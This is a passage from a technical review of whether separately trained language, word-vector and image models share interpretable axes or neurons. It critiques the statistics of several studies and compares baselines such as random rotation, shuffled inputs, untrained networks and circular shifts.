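The null hypothesis is that the languages share no axes. It assumes that their components are unrelated, and that ICA whitened each language's embeddings correctly but then applied a random final rotation. The squared correlation between two axes should then roughly follow a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. Theory sets the first of its two parameters to 1/2, and the test estimates the second, β, from the data.

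The mean of this distribution is (1/2)/(1/2 + β). If q is the average squared correlation under the null hypothesis, then

β = (1/q − 1)/2

Hyvärinen and Ramkumar noticed that q can be found without any random rotations. It equals the average squared correlation in the observed table, because rotating the axes of either language changes the individual correlations but not the sum of their squares. For example, two perfectly matched pairs of axes have correlations of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Rotating one language's axes by 45 degrees turns all four into 0.71 or −0.71, but the squares still add up to 2.

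The test then compares each component's similarity to its best partner with this distribution, correcting for having picked the best of many. It is stricter about starting a group than adding to one, because inventing a shared axis is a worse error than adding one wrong member. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka set both error rates to 1%. With their data, two components needed a similarity of at least 0.147 to start a group, and a component from the third language needed at least 0.111 to join.

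These thresholds imply a q of about 1/1,240, the value unrelated axes would produce with 1,240 independent words. This effective sample size is far below the dictionary's 6,903 words. Some of the gap comes from real matches, which raise the average squared correlation and so make the test slightly too strict.

Long tails could make the test too lenient. In simulations, Hyvärinen and Ramkumar found at least one false group in up to 15% of cases, against a target of 10%, when the noise had longer tails than a Gaussian. That noise had an excess kurtosis of 3, while a typical axis in these languages has 12 or more. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar also warn that the test accepts any pattern that recurs, including artefacts. These might come from the scanner in brain scans, or from word frequency or stray foreign text in word vectors.

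### The shared axes

The test found 47 groups. Of these, 26 included all three languages, 10 only Japanese and Chinese, 7 only English and Japanese, and 4 only English and Chinese. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka labelled each axis with its three top words. Here are five of the groups, with the Japanese and Chinese words in translation:

| English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| boat, sail, buoy | fishing industry, fisherman, whaling | fisherman, sampan, whaling |
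| nun, pope, monk | doctrine, worship, congregation | grace, Christ, prayer |
| sum, cosine, ray | multiplication, integer, mapping | equation, vector, tangent |
| war, army, navy | trench, division, infantry | cavalry, infantry, army |
| verb, noun, word | fluency, pronunciation, dialect | speech, fluency, proverb |

The topics clearly correspond, and the ships-and-sea axis from the original study appears again. It is less clear whether each row represents a single property. In the last row, the English words are mostly grammar terms, while the Japanese words are about speaking. Both concern language, but the English label would be slightly wrong for the Japanese axis.

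A flaw in the experiment is that its second step included components that had failed the first. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka tested 118 components from every language, although only 64 Japanese and 104 Chinese ones had passed the first step's threshold of 0.8. The other 54 Japanese and 14 Chinese components had failed it, so some of the 47 groups may contain an unstable axis. A strong match in another language is evidence that such an axis is real, but a group containing one hasn't passed both checks.

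It's also unclear which words the test used. The paper describes comparing translated pairs, but says that the tables of components had 50,000 columns, one per word, and only 6,903 of those words came from the shared dictionary. If the test compared all 50,000 columns, most would have paired unrelated words. A correlation of 0.8 over the real pairs would then shrink to about 0.11, which is at the lower threshold, and the test would have missed many real matches.

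#### What the raters agreed on

Five people who knew all three languages judged whether the top words of the matched axes belonged to the same category of meaning. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.364 and conclude that the axes agree fairly well with human judgement.

But kappa measures how much the raters agreed with each other. It would be just as high if they had all agreed that the axes didn't match. Two raters gave the same answer 70.2% of the time, compared with 53.1% expected by chance, so

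κ = (0.702 − 0.531)/(1 − 0.531) = 0.364

The paper doesn't give the share of "yes" answers, but the chance agreement of 0.531 leaves two possibilities. If a share p of the answers were "yes", two random answers would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.531 when p is about 62% or 38%. So even at the higher value, more than a third of the answers were "no" (the words did not share a meaning). Three words are very little evidence of what an axis represents, so some of these answers may reflect poor labels rather than false matches.

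### What "nearly universal" can mean

Yamagiwa and colleagues use the phrase for axes that appear in all seven of their languages, and they mostly judge this by eye. In the retest, the shared axes can be counted. All three languages share 26 axes, which is 22% of the 118 tested and 9% of the 300 that ICA returned. Axes shared by at least two languages make up 40% of those tested and 16% of those returned, and even these shares would not normally count as nearly universal.

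The two studies conflict less than this suggests. Yamagiwa and colleagues show their best 100 axes, which is fewer than the 118 English axes that were stable. An axis that depends on the random start is unlikely to reappear in six other languages, so sorting by average correlation would have moved the unstable axes towards the end of the list. The low translation accuracy is also consistent with many axes being poorly matched, because every axis contributes to the distance between two words.

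The count of 26 could easily be too low, because it leaves out any feature that ICA splits differently in one language, even if all three languages represent it. Japanese and Chinese are also very different from English, and translation with ICA axes worked best for Spanish. On the other hand, all the vectors in both multilingual comparisons came from one algorithm, so the algorithm itself could account for some of the similarity.

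The best-supported reading is that a few dozen broad topics, such as religion, the sea, mathematics and war, each have their own ICA axis in several languages. People everywhere write about these topics, using words that rarely appear in writing about other topics, and ICA finds such features most easily. There is no such evidence for most of the 300 axes. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka also tried BERT, using translated TED talks, but ICA didn't converge, which they attribute to too little data.

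### Separately trained language models

More recent studies compare whole language models, each trained on a single language. They find strong agreement between the models, but they test whether the models share a space up to rotation, not whether the models share axes.

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) ran translated sentences through small models for nine languages. They compared every pair of models using centred kernel alignment, the similarity score described earlier that rotation does not change. In the last layer it averaged 0.78, compared with 0.17 after they shuffled the sentences of one language. Related languages scored higher than unrelated ones, with 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Five larger models from different research groups, each with about a billion parameters, averaged 0.71, compared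 with 0.18 after shuffling.

They then fitted a rotation on about 4,000 sentence pairs and used it to find translations among roughly 1,000 new sentences. The correct translation ranked first 88.7% of the time with the rotation and 0.2% without it. Two models with identical axes in a different order would also fail without a map between them, so the 0.2% isn't evidence against shared axes. To test for shared axes, Zhou and colleagues would have had to restrict the map to reordering the axes.

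The rotation also worked on a different task. Zhou and colleagues gave an English model a sentence about one country's capital, and gave a second model a sentence in its own language about another country's capital. They then replaced the second model's representation of its country with the rotated English one. Depending on the language, this made the second model more likely to give the English model's answer in 66% to 85% of cases. Random replacements had this effect about half the time, and the second model's own representation of the English sentence's country had it in 76% to 98% of cases. Stray English text in the other languages' training data is unlikely to explain the result, since it made up at most 0.1% of that data.

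Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) got lower numbers with a different measure in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, which compared English, French and Chinese versions of BERT on translations of *The Little Prince*. They fitted a rotation on 825 sentences and tested it on the rest. The correlation between rotated and real vectors was on average only 0.115 higher than for untrained models, with a peak of 0.154 in the later middle layers. The small sample probably explains part of why the difference was so small. If these models have 768 dimensions, as the English BERT above does, they fitted the rotation on little more than one sentence per dimension.

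If two spaces were exact rotations of each other, ICA would find the same axes in both. Real spaces are only approximate rotations, and this made a large difference in the fastText results. On the same independently trained vectors, a rotation translated 85.0% of words correctly, but matched ICA axes translated only 19.5%. So we can't use the 88.7% that Zhou and colleagues report to infer how many individual axes their models share. Running ICA several times on each model with their translated sentences, and matching only the axes that recur across runs, could help answer that.

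## Testing neuron matches against baselines

The chance formulas given earlier assume independent inputs and axes without extreme values. Real networks often violate both assumptions, so most studies measure the chance level with a baseline instead. They repeat the same matching on data in which they have broken the correspondence being tested. Different ways of breaking it preserve different properties of the data, so a match can beat one baseline but not another.

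### Random rotation

Randomly rotating a model's axes keeps the information in its representation but replaces each axis with a mixture of the original ones. If the real axes don't match better than the rotated ones, the matches are no evidence that the models share more than a subspace.

Gurnee and colleagues used this baseline on five GPT-2 language models, a to e, that differed only in their random seed. They ran 100 million tokens of text through each model and correlated every neuron of model a with every neuron of the other four. They then multiplied the activations of each layer in the other four models by a matrix of random Gaussian numbers and repeated the correlations. This is only approximately a rotation, because the new axes aren't exactly at right angles, but it is enough for this comparison because each new axis is a random mixture of the layer's neurons.

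The excess correlation of neuron i is the average, over the other four models m, of

(highest r between i and any neuron of m) − (highest r between i and any rotated axis of m)

Here is a made-up example for one neuron of model a:

| Other model | Best neuron | Best rotated axis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| c | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| d | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| e | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
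| Average | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, so this neuron would just qualify. In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was nearly the same in Pythia-160M but 4.16% in the small GPT-2.

Two other findings suggest that these matches are real. A neuron with a good partner in one model usually had a good partner in all four. For universal neurons, the best correlation differed by only 0.105 on average between the most and least similar models. Best partners also tended to be at similar depths in their networks, even though the search covered all layers equally.

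The low share also fits the small advantage that de Varda and colleagues found for models' own axes over rotated ones. If 1.3% of axes have an excess of about 0.6 and the rest have none, the average rises by less than 0.01. A network can therefore have a few very good matches even if most of its axes do little better than random mixtures.

*SharedSAE* (2026) matched the raw coordinates of the vectors that pass between layers in different language models, and the median best correlation was 0.14 in absolute value. With 300,000 independent inputs and a few thousand candidates, chance would produce less than 0.01. But 0.14 could easily come from a shared subspace, in which case rotated coordinates would match about as well, so the rotation baseline is needed too.

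#### Turning the axes gradually

A researcher can also rotate the axes in small steps. Khosla and Williams did this with image classifiers trained from different seeds, and the agreement fell gradually as they turned one network's axes away from their original directions. De Varda and colleagues used eleven steps and averaged over ten random rotations. A gradual decline is more convincing than a single comparison, since one random rotation might match unusually badly.

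Random rotation can also give the baseline an unfair advantage. In the late layers of GPT-2 XL, de Varda and colleagues found that all the axes follow one shared direction with the same sign, whereas randomly rotated axes follow it with either sign. When the researchers matched the model to voxels in brain scans by signed correlation, only the rotated axes could pair with voxels of either sign. The original axes' advantage over rotated ones became marginal in this comparison, although the study's other conclusions held. Using absolute correlations avoids this problem.

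#### What rotation leaves standing

A neuron can pass the rotation baseline without representing anything sophisticated. The most common universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found were active for one particular word or part of a word. Others were active depending only on a token's position in the text. These are real matches, but they don't show that two models share an understanding of the text's subject.

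Rotation also changes the distribution of an axis's values. Each layer of the medium GPT-2 has 4,096 neurons, and a rotated axis mixes them, so its values are usually closer to Gaussian than those of a rarely active neuron. Rotated axes are therefore unlikely to reproduce matches that depend on a few extreme values.

Suppose two neurons both output 50 on the first token of every 512-token text, and their values on the other 511 tokens are unrelated, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation will be 0.83. A random mixture of thousands of neurons would heavily dilute this spike, since most of them lack it, so the pair would probably count as universal. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that responded to the special token marking the start of a text. Recalculating the correlation without the first token would show whether such neurons share anything else.

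A similar problem can affect less extreme neurons. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many universal neurons seemed to have near-duplicates within the same model, though few of these had nearly identical weights. One explanation they suggest is that the neurons respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones. If so, two neurons in different models could also be highly correlated but behave differently on rare inputs.

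### How the threshold changes the count

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled threshold for calling a neuron universal. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) tested three thresholds on five small GPT-2 models, using 5 million tokens. The table shows the percentage of neurons above each threshold at three points in training.

| Training steps | Above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
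|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At 300,000 steps, these percentages correspond to about 4,180, 2,100 and 890 of the model's 36,864 neurons. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the count by almost five, while tripling the training raises it by only about a fifth. The increase during training appears at every threshold, so it is more reliable than any single count. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, which would be unlikely if most had passed by chance.

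At a threshold of 0.5, Nandan and colleagues' 5.71% is higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found for the small GPT-2. Part of the reason may be that Nandan and colleagues scored each pair of models separately instead of averaging over four. Scored this way, the neuron in the made-up example would count as universal when compared with models b, c and d but not e. Many more neurons lie just below 0.5 than just above it, so variation between models moves more neurons above the threshold than below it. The studies also used different amounts of text and models at different stages of training.

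#### What a correlation of 0.5 means

Dravid and colleagues describe a simple model that helps interpret these numbers. Suppose each of two matched neurons is the sum of a shared feature and some interference that is unrelated in the two networks. If the feature contributes s times as much variance as the interference in one neuron, and s′ times as much in the other, their correlation is

r = 1 / √( (1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s′) )

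When s and s′ are both 1, only half of each neuron's variance comes from the shared feature, and r is 0.5. A correlation of 0.8 requires the feature to contribute four times as much variance as everything else. Under this model, a match at 0.5 is good evidence that the neurons share a feature, but a poor reason to give them the same label.

#### A ceiling on excess correlation

Subtracting the baseline limits the excess correlation a neuron can have. If a neuron correlates at 0.5 with the best rotated axis, its excess can't be above 0.5, even if it correlates perfectly with a neuron in the other network. Neurons that follow a strong direction shared by much of their layer therefore have difficulty qualifying as universal.

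*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) avoids this problem for similarity scores in general. It shuffles the pairing of inputs many times, finds a threshold τ that few of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescales the real score. Anything at or below τ becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. If the highest possible score is 1, a straight-line rescaling with these properties is

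(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

With a threshold of 0.5, a correlation of 0.95 would become 0.9 instead of 0.45. The method is meant to correct for the higher scores that wide or deep networks can get by chance. One could apply the same rescaling to a rotation baseline, although Gurnee and colleagues didn't.

### Shuffled inputs

Shuffling the order of one model's inputs breaks their pairing with the other model's inputs. If the same shuffle applies to all of a model's neurons, each neuron keeps its values, including any extreme ones, and its correlations with other neurons in the same model. The number of candidate matches also stays the same.

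Dravid and colleagues used this baseline to study Rosetta Neurons, which are neurons in different models that are each other's best match. They compared pairs of similarly sized language models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. Each comparison used about 10 million tokens. They also matched image generators with image recognition models on 50,000 generated images.

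In both kinds of model, the number of Rosetta Neurons followed a power law,

matches = c × (number of neurons)^α

where α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, ten times as many neurons would give about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match would fall by 60%.

Dravid and colleagues shuffled one model's token positions three times for each pair of models. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and their number no longer followed the power law. The power law therefore cannot come only from the number of candidates or the distribution of each neuron's values.

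The exponent also stayed in a narrow range when Dravid and colleagues used the looser k-best version of the mutual best rule, although the number of matches rose. The image model DINOv2 followed the trend, but its successor, DINOv3, showed no clear pattern. They suspect this is because DINOv3's training put an extra constraint on its internal representations.

#### What shuffling leaves standing

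Shuffling doesn't test whether models share individual axes. Two models with the same subspace but differently rotated axes would still have correlations well above the shuffled level. Shuffling also can't distinguish an interesting shared feature from a trivial one, because it removes the correlation caused by any input property that affects both models.

A restricted shuffle can help detect matches that reflect only trivial features. To test whether a match depends only on a token's position, a researcher could swap tokens only with others at the same position in different texts. Two neurons that track position alone would remain correlated, raising the baseline and showing that position explains their match. Swapping only between occurrences of the same word would test whether the match depends on anything beyond the word itself. The next section applies the same idea to images and their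 class names.

*SharedSAE* used a related control for how often features are active. It trained one set of SAE features for several language models, so each feature had a counterpart in the other models. The control randomly shuffled these counterparts 100 times among features with similar activation frequencies. The correlation fell to about zero, so similar frequency alone could not explain the agreement.

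A random-swap control would be too lenient for partners chosen by correlation, because it measures how well an average pair agrees, while the matching picks the best of many. The baseline has to repeat the search for partners after each shuffle.

#### Shuffling single tokens can be too lenient

Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, and shuffling tokens one by one removes this dependence. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that are active throughout medical texts. If a neuron's value is constant within each document, 10 million tokens from 10,000 documents of equal length provide only 10,000 independent observations of that neuron.

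If a neuron and its candidate partners are all constant within documents, the best of 100,000 unrelated candidates would have a correlation of about 0.044. After a shuffle of single tokens, the best would reach only about 0.0014, so the baseline would be about 30 times too low. Shuffling whole documents avoids this. A baseline that is too low matters less for strong matches, such as those with a correlation of 0.5, than for weak ones that appear significant only because there are so many tokens.

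### Untrained networks

Two networks with random weights can serve as a baseline if they have the same architecture and receive the same inputs as the trained networks. Comparing them shows how many matches the architecture and inputs can produce without training.

Dravid and colleagues found few matches between untrained networks of either kind, and the number of matches did not consistently increase with network size. They also compared pairs of Pythia models of the same size but with different seeds, at several points in training. The last column is the number of matches expected if all the correlations were independent, which the next part explains.

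| Model | Neurons | Untrained | After 1,000 steps | Fully trained | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 3,072 | 51 | 254 | 517 | 1,536 |
| Pythia-31M | 6,144 | 101 | 630 | 778 | 3,072 |
| Pythia-70M | 12,288 | 143 | 417 | 1,535 | 6,144 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 97 | 5,192 | 3,156 | 18,432 |
| Pythia-410M | 98,304 | 106 | 9,770 | 5,178 | 49,152 |

In the fully trained models, the number of matches grows with the number of neurons as a power law with an exponent of 0.68. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of neurons grows 32-fold but the number of matches only tenfold. All these models saw the same amount of text at each step, so larger models don't have more matches just because they trained on more data.

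The count after 1,000 steps is harder to interpret. The 410M models had 9,770 matches then, almost twice as many as at the end of training. Both models may have quickly learned neurons for the same common words and later replaced some of them. But the mutual best rule has no minimum correlation, so many of these matches could also be weak. Counting only pairs above a fixed correlation, and shuffling the inputs at this checkpoint, would help tell these explanations apart. Without these checks, a higher count is weak evidence that two models share more features.

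Untrained networks can also score surprisingly high on other measures, such as the average correlation that Brown and colleagues computed for image classifiers. Two random networks may both respond to the same coarse properties of an image, such as its brightness, so the average correlation between their neurons can be high even if few pairs are mutual best partners.

### Why chance matches have to be measured

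A simple calculation suggests that far more mutual best pairs should arise by chance than Dravid and colleagues found. Suppose each model has n neurons and all n² correlations are independent random numbers. A pair is mutually best if its correlation is the highest in both its row and its column. The row and column together contain 2n − 1 entries, each equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is 1/(2n − 1). The expected number of mutual best pairs is therefore

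n² / (2n − 1)

which is slightly more than n/2. For the 3,072 neurons of Pythia-14M, this gives 1,536 pairs. That is 30 times the untrained count and almost three times the fully trained count.

Anyone who used this formula as a baseline would conclude that the trained models match worse than chance. The formula assumes that the correlations are independent, which they aren't in these networks, so the null count has to come from real activations.

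The likely reason for the low counts is that neurons within a network are correlated with each other. Suppose that many of model A's neurons partly follow one common signal. After shuffling, some neuron in model B will happen to correlate with that signal more than the others do, and it will become the favourite partner of many neurons in A. The same can happen in the other direction. Here is an extreme example with made-up chance correlations:

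| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| A2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Every neuron in A has B1 as its best partner, and every neuron in B has A3, so A3 and B1 are the only mutual best pair. A table built the same way with thousands of rows and columns would also have only one. If the correlations were independent, three neurons per model would average 1.8 mutual best pairs. Dravid and colleagues don't explain their low counts this way, but measuring how often each neuron is chosen as a best partner after shuffling could test the explanation.

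If this explanation is right, the mutual best rule is a much weaker filter for axes that are uncorrelated within each model, such as those from PCA or ICA. Two unrelated models with 300 ICA axes each would have about 150 mutual best pairs by chance, which is half the axes in each model. So we can't assume that other kinds of axes would have counts as low as those for neurons.

### Circular shifts for ordered data

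When inputs have a natural order, such as the moments of a video, shuffling them individually destroys the similarity between neighbours. The earlier comparison of three multimodal models on *Friends* used circular shifts, which preserve that similarity.

In that comparison, *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* left out shifts smaller than 5% of the series in either direction, since these might leave the two models nearly aligned. For each of the remaining 12,044 shifts, it reran the Hungarian method on the shifted data to find the best one-to-one matching.

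Repeating the matching after each shift makes the baseline stricter. The highest average absolute correlation with new partners was almost 0.04. If the experimenters had kept the original partners, unrelated features would have averaged only about 0.007, assuming independent time points.

| Models | Matched features | Highest after any shift | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni and Ming-flash-omni | 0.526 | 0.038 | 0.041 |
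| Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o | 0.534 | 0.039 | 0.042 |
| Ming-flash-omni and MiniCPM-o | 0.507 | 0.038 | 0.037 |

The p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1), where k is the number of shifts that do at least as well as the real data and N is the total number of shifts. No shift came close, so p was 1/12,045, or about 0.00008, for each pair of models. Correcting for testing three pairs raised it to 3/12,045, or about 0.00025. These are the smallest values possible with this number of shifts.

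The result is strong evidence that the matched features are related as a group. It doesn't show that every pair is correct, because the test uses the average over about 185 pairs. Testing a single pair would require comparing its correlation with the highest correlation the same feature reaches after each shift.

The experimenters also selected, before the shifts, the features in each model that followed the same brain responses. Two features that follow the same signal will correlate somewhat with each other. For example, if each correlates at 0.4 with a brain response and they share nothing else, they will correlate at 0.16. This is well above the shifted baseline but far below 0.5, so the selection probably explains only part of the agreement.

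The last column of the table comes from a second control, which matched random sets of the same size drawn from the other SAE features. These random sets contain only about 1% to 2% of each model's SAE features, so even if every feature had a perfect counterpart in the other model, that counterpart would almost always be missing from the other random set. The low correlations therefore don't show that features related to brain activity are shared between models much more than other features are. A fairer control would search for partners among all of the other model's features.

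### Choosing a baseline

The table shows which errors each baseline can detect if the researcher repeats the whole matching each time. "Partly" means the baseline reproduces some of the error but may underestimate it.

| Possible error | Random rotation | Shuffled inputs | Untrained networks | Circular shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The match is only the best of many chance correlations | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
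| The models share a subspace but not individual axes | Yes | No | No | No |
| A few extreme values coincide by accident | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| The architecture and inputs produce the match without training | No | No | Yes | No |
| Neighbouring inputs are alike, so there are fewer independent observations | Partly | Only if whole documents or scenes stay together | Partly | Yes |
| Both axes follow a trivial property, such as position in the text | No | Only if the shuffle preserves that property | No | Only if the shift preserves that property |

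## Linking text and image models through class names

An image model and a text model can't process the same input, so matching their axes requires a link between photographs and words. Yamagiwa and colleagues used the class names of ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as "beer bottle" and "king snake". They concluded that images and words share the axes ICA finds, just as different languages do. But a class name links a photograph to a word much more loosely than a dictionary entry links words in two languages, which makes the evidence harder to judge.

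### The ImageNet experiment

Yamagiwa and colleagues took each image's representation from the layer just before the last in five image models. They applied ICA to each model separately and matched the axes of four of them to those of the fifth, ViT-Base. They then linked ViT-Base to English fastText:

1. Split each class name into words and keep those in the fastText vocabulary. "King snake, kingsnake" gives "king" and "snake".
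2. Pair all 100 images of the class with each word. This gives 100 pairs for "king" and 100 for "snake".
3. Weight each pair inversely to its frequency.
4. Correlate the ViT-Base axes with the fastText axes over these pairs, and assign partners with the greedy rule.
5. Sort the matched axes by correlation, and put the other four models' axes in the same order.

They dropped any class whose name contained no word in the vocabulary. The paper doesn't define "frequency" for step 3, but the rule from the BERT comparison would give every word a total weight of 1. "King" also occurs in the names of the king penguin, king crab and lion ("king of beasts"), so each of its 400 pairs would have a weight of 1/400.

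The main result is a plot of the first 100 matched axes, with 1,500 images and 500 words. With ICA, the images and words chosen for an axis mostly have high values on that axis and low values on the others, a pattern that isn't visible with PCA. The paper describes only one axis in detail, which concerns alcohol. Pictures of bottles and beer have high values on it in ViT-Base, ResMLP-12, Swin-S and RegNetY-200MF, and the words plotted for the matching fastText axis include "beer", "bottle" and "wine". The description doesn't mention the fifth model, ResNet-18.

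The label "alcohol" fits, but the image axis might instead follow the shape of a bottle while the fastText axis follows drinks. ImageNet also has classes for pill bottles and red wine, so checking which of them scores higher on the image axis would help to decide between these readings.

The paper's text, tables and captions give no correlation between an image axis and a word axis. Its correlation plots compare English with Spanish, fastText with BERT, and ViT-Base with ResMLP-12 (both image models). The claim about text and images therefore rests on the plot of selected images and words. The calculations below are not from the paper and illustrate how to interpret the missing correlations.

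### How many observations are there?

Suppose one of the missing correlations were 0.08. With 100,000 independent images, the standard error would be 0.0032, so the correlation would be 25 standard errors above zero. But fastText has only one value per axis for "snake", and all 100 photographs of king snakes are paired with that value. If each of the 1,000 classes is counted as one observation instead, the standard error is 0.032 and the same correlation is only 2.5 standard errors above zero.

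The right number depends on how similar the images of a class are. Let ρ be the within-class correlation of an image axis, meaning the correlation between its values for two random images from the same class. To keep things simple, suppose that each class has one word of its own and that both axes have mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation is then the average, over 1,000 classes, of the word's value times the image axis's class average. A class average over 100 images has variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/100, so for unrelated axes the variance of the correlation is

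(ρ + (1 − ρ)/100) / 1,000 = (1 + 99ρ) / 100,000

The factor 1 + 99ρ is called the design effect. Dividing the number of images by it gives the effective sample size.

| Within-class correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error | 0.08 in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.003 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 9,174 | 0.010 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 1,980 | 0.022 | 3.6 |
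| 0.9 | 90.1 | 1,110 | 0.030 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 2.5 |

An axis that tracks the kind of object in the picture should have a high ρ, and these are the axes that could match a word axis. An axis for brightness or background colour would have a lower ρ.

Greedy matching also picks the best of many candidates. With 100,000 images, the highest correlation in a table of 276 by 300 unrelated axes would average about 0.014 if the images were independent, 0.10 if ρ is 0.5, and 0.14 if ρ is 1. A correlation of 0.08 is well above the first average but below the other two.

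#### Related classes

Even 1,000 may be too high, because the classes are not independent of each other. Roughly 120 of them are breeds of dog, which look alike and have names that occur in similar texts. In the extreme case, all breeds have the same value on the image axis and the same value on the word axis. They then count as one observation with 120 times the normal weight, and if the other 880 classes are independent, the effective sample size is

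1,000² / (120² + 880) ≈ 65

If the dog breeds in ImageNet share all their variance on each axis, the standard error rises to 0.12, so a correlation of 0.08 could easily arise by chance. If they share only half, the effective sample size is about 219. Dogs are the largest group of similar classes, but ImageNet also has many birds, snakes and vehicles.

Shared words have a similar effect. Many dog breeds have "terrier" in their names, and fastText uses the same vector for that word in every name. Weighting words by inverse frequency stops "terrier" from dominating the correlation, but doesn't add observations.

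### Averages and single images

A researcher could also average each image axis over the 100 images of a class before correlating it with the words. This would give a higher correlation from the same data. Since the word's value is constant within a class, differences between images of the same class can't contribute to the match and only add variance to the image axis. The two correlations are related by

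r over images = r over class averages × √(share of variance between classes)

If half of the image axis's variance lies between classes, a correlation of 0.50 over class averages becomes 0.50 × √0.5 = 0.35 over single images. A perfect correlation of 1 would become 0.71.

Both numbers are correct, but a published correlation means little unless the researchers say whether they computed it from averages or single images. Averaging doesn't strengthen the evidence. The correlation and its standard error shrink by the same factor from averages to single images, so both versions are about 16 standard errors above zero in this example. The advantage of averaging is that the table then has 1,000 rows, which makes the number of observations obvious.

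Yamagiwa and colleagues matched ViT-Base to ResMLP-12 image by image, so their correlations can also reflect differences between images of the same class. A text–image correlation over single images would be lower even if the axes matched equally well at the class level. A fair comparison of the two correlations would require class averages for both.

Class names can't be used to test distinctions finer than the classes themselves. Suppose an image axis has high values for full beer bottles and low values for empty ones. The data has no word for this difference, so the experiment can't show whether a text model has a corresponding axis.

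### Words with the wrong meaning

Splitting class names into words brings in meanings unrelated to the pictures. The fastText vector for "king" mostly reflects royalty, but the experiment pairs it with photographs of snakes, penguins, crabs and lions. It also pairs "tiger" with tiger sharks and tiger beetles as well as tigers, and "dog" with sausages, because of the class name "hot dog".

Whole names can be ambiguous too. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. It also has a class for the Cardigan, a breed of corgi, and another for the cardigan, a piece of clothing. A text model with one vector per word has to use the same vector for both classes in each pair.

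Most of these errors should make real matches look weaker. If every name contained one relevant word and one unrelated word, with equal weights, a correlation of 0.50 would fall to 0.25. So the experiment could easily have missed some shared axes.

A false match could still arise when two properties occur in the same classes. Tigers and tiger cats both have stripes, and both have "tiger" in their names, so an image axis that follows stripes could correlate with a text axis for big cats. Shuffling the names wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the correlation depends on the real names. A researcher would have to look at classes that have only one of the two properties, such as zebras and lions.

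### What the plot leaves out

The plot also shows the matches selectively. For each ViT-Base axis, Yamagiwa and colleagues took the five classes with the highest average values and chose three images at random from each. For fastText, they showed only one word per class, the one with the highest value on the matching axis.

This choice favours agreement. If a name has three words whose values on an unrelated axis are Gaussian, the highest is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.56 for two words. The rule also hides words with the wrong meaning. On an axis for reptiles, the plot would show "snake" and leave out "king", although "king" still counts towards the correlation.

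The same rule produced no clear pattern for PCA, so the selection can't explain the ICA plot by itself. But ICA axes have longer tails, and picking the highest of several values has a larger effect when some values are extreme. Rerunning the whole procedure, including the choice of words for the plot, with shuffled class names would show how much of the pattern remains.

The number of axes that survived the matching between image models is no better as evidence. ViT-Base has 768 axes, and the other models have 384, 768, 512 and 368. If partners were assigned at random, the expected number of axes with a partner in all four models would be

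768 × (384/768) × (768/768) × (512/768) × (368/768) ≈ 123

The actual numbers were 276 for ICA and 292 for PCA. Both are more than twice the random figure, so the same ViT-Base axes tend to be matched in different models. For PCA, this may be because the lowest-variance components are mostly noise and remain unmatched in every comparison, which would increase the overlap even if none of the matches were good.

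### What the image models were trained on

ViT-Base is a doubtful choice as the link to text because it is the image half of a CLIP model. CLIP training moves the vectors of each image and its caption closer together. An axis for alcohol in ViT-Base could therefore come from the captions.

Yamagiwa and colleagues reply that ViT-Base also aligns well with models such as ResMLP-12 and Swin-S, which suggests that its match with fastText isn't merely a result of CLIP's training on text. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect because they matched the other image models only to ViT-Base, not to fastText.

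Two axes that each correlate with a third don't necessarily correlate with each other. Suppose a ViT-Base axis correlates at 0.5 with a fastText axis and at 0.8 with a ResMLP axis, all measured on the same data. The correlation between the fastText and ResMLP axes can then be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92. It has to be positive only if the squares of the two known correlations add up to more than 1, and here they add up to 0.89. In the plot, ResMLP and Swin-S have high values for many of the right images, so the true correlations are probably positive for some axes. Matching ResMLP directly to fastText would show whether they are.

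The other four models were almost certainly also trained on human categories, using labels for the same 1,000 classes. The paper doesn't describe their training, but their weights have the names of standard ImageNet classifiers in a public library. A classifier has to make those classes easy to tell apart in its second-to-last layer, so shared labels alone may well give two classifiers similar axes there.

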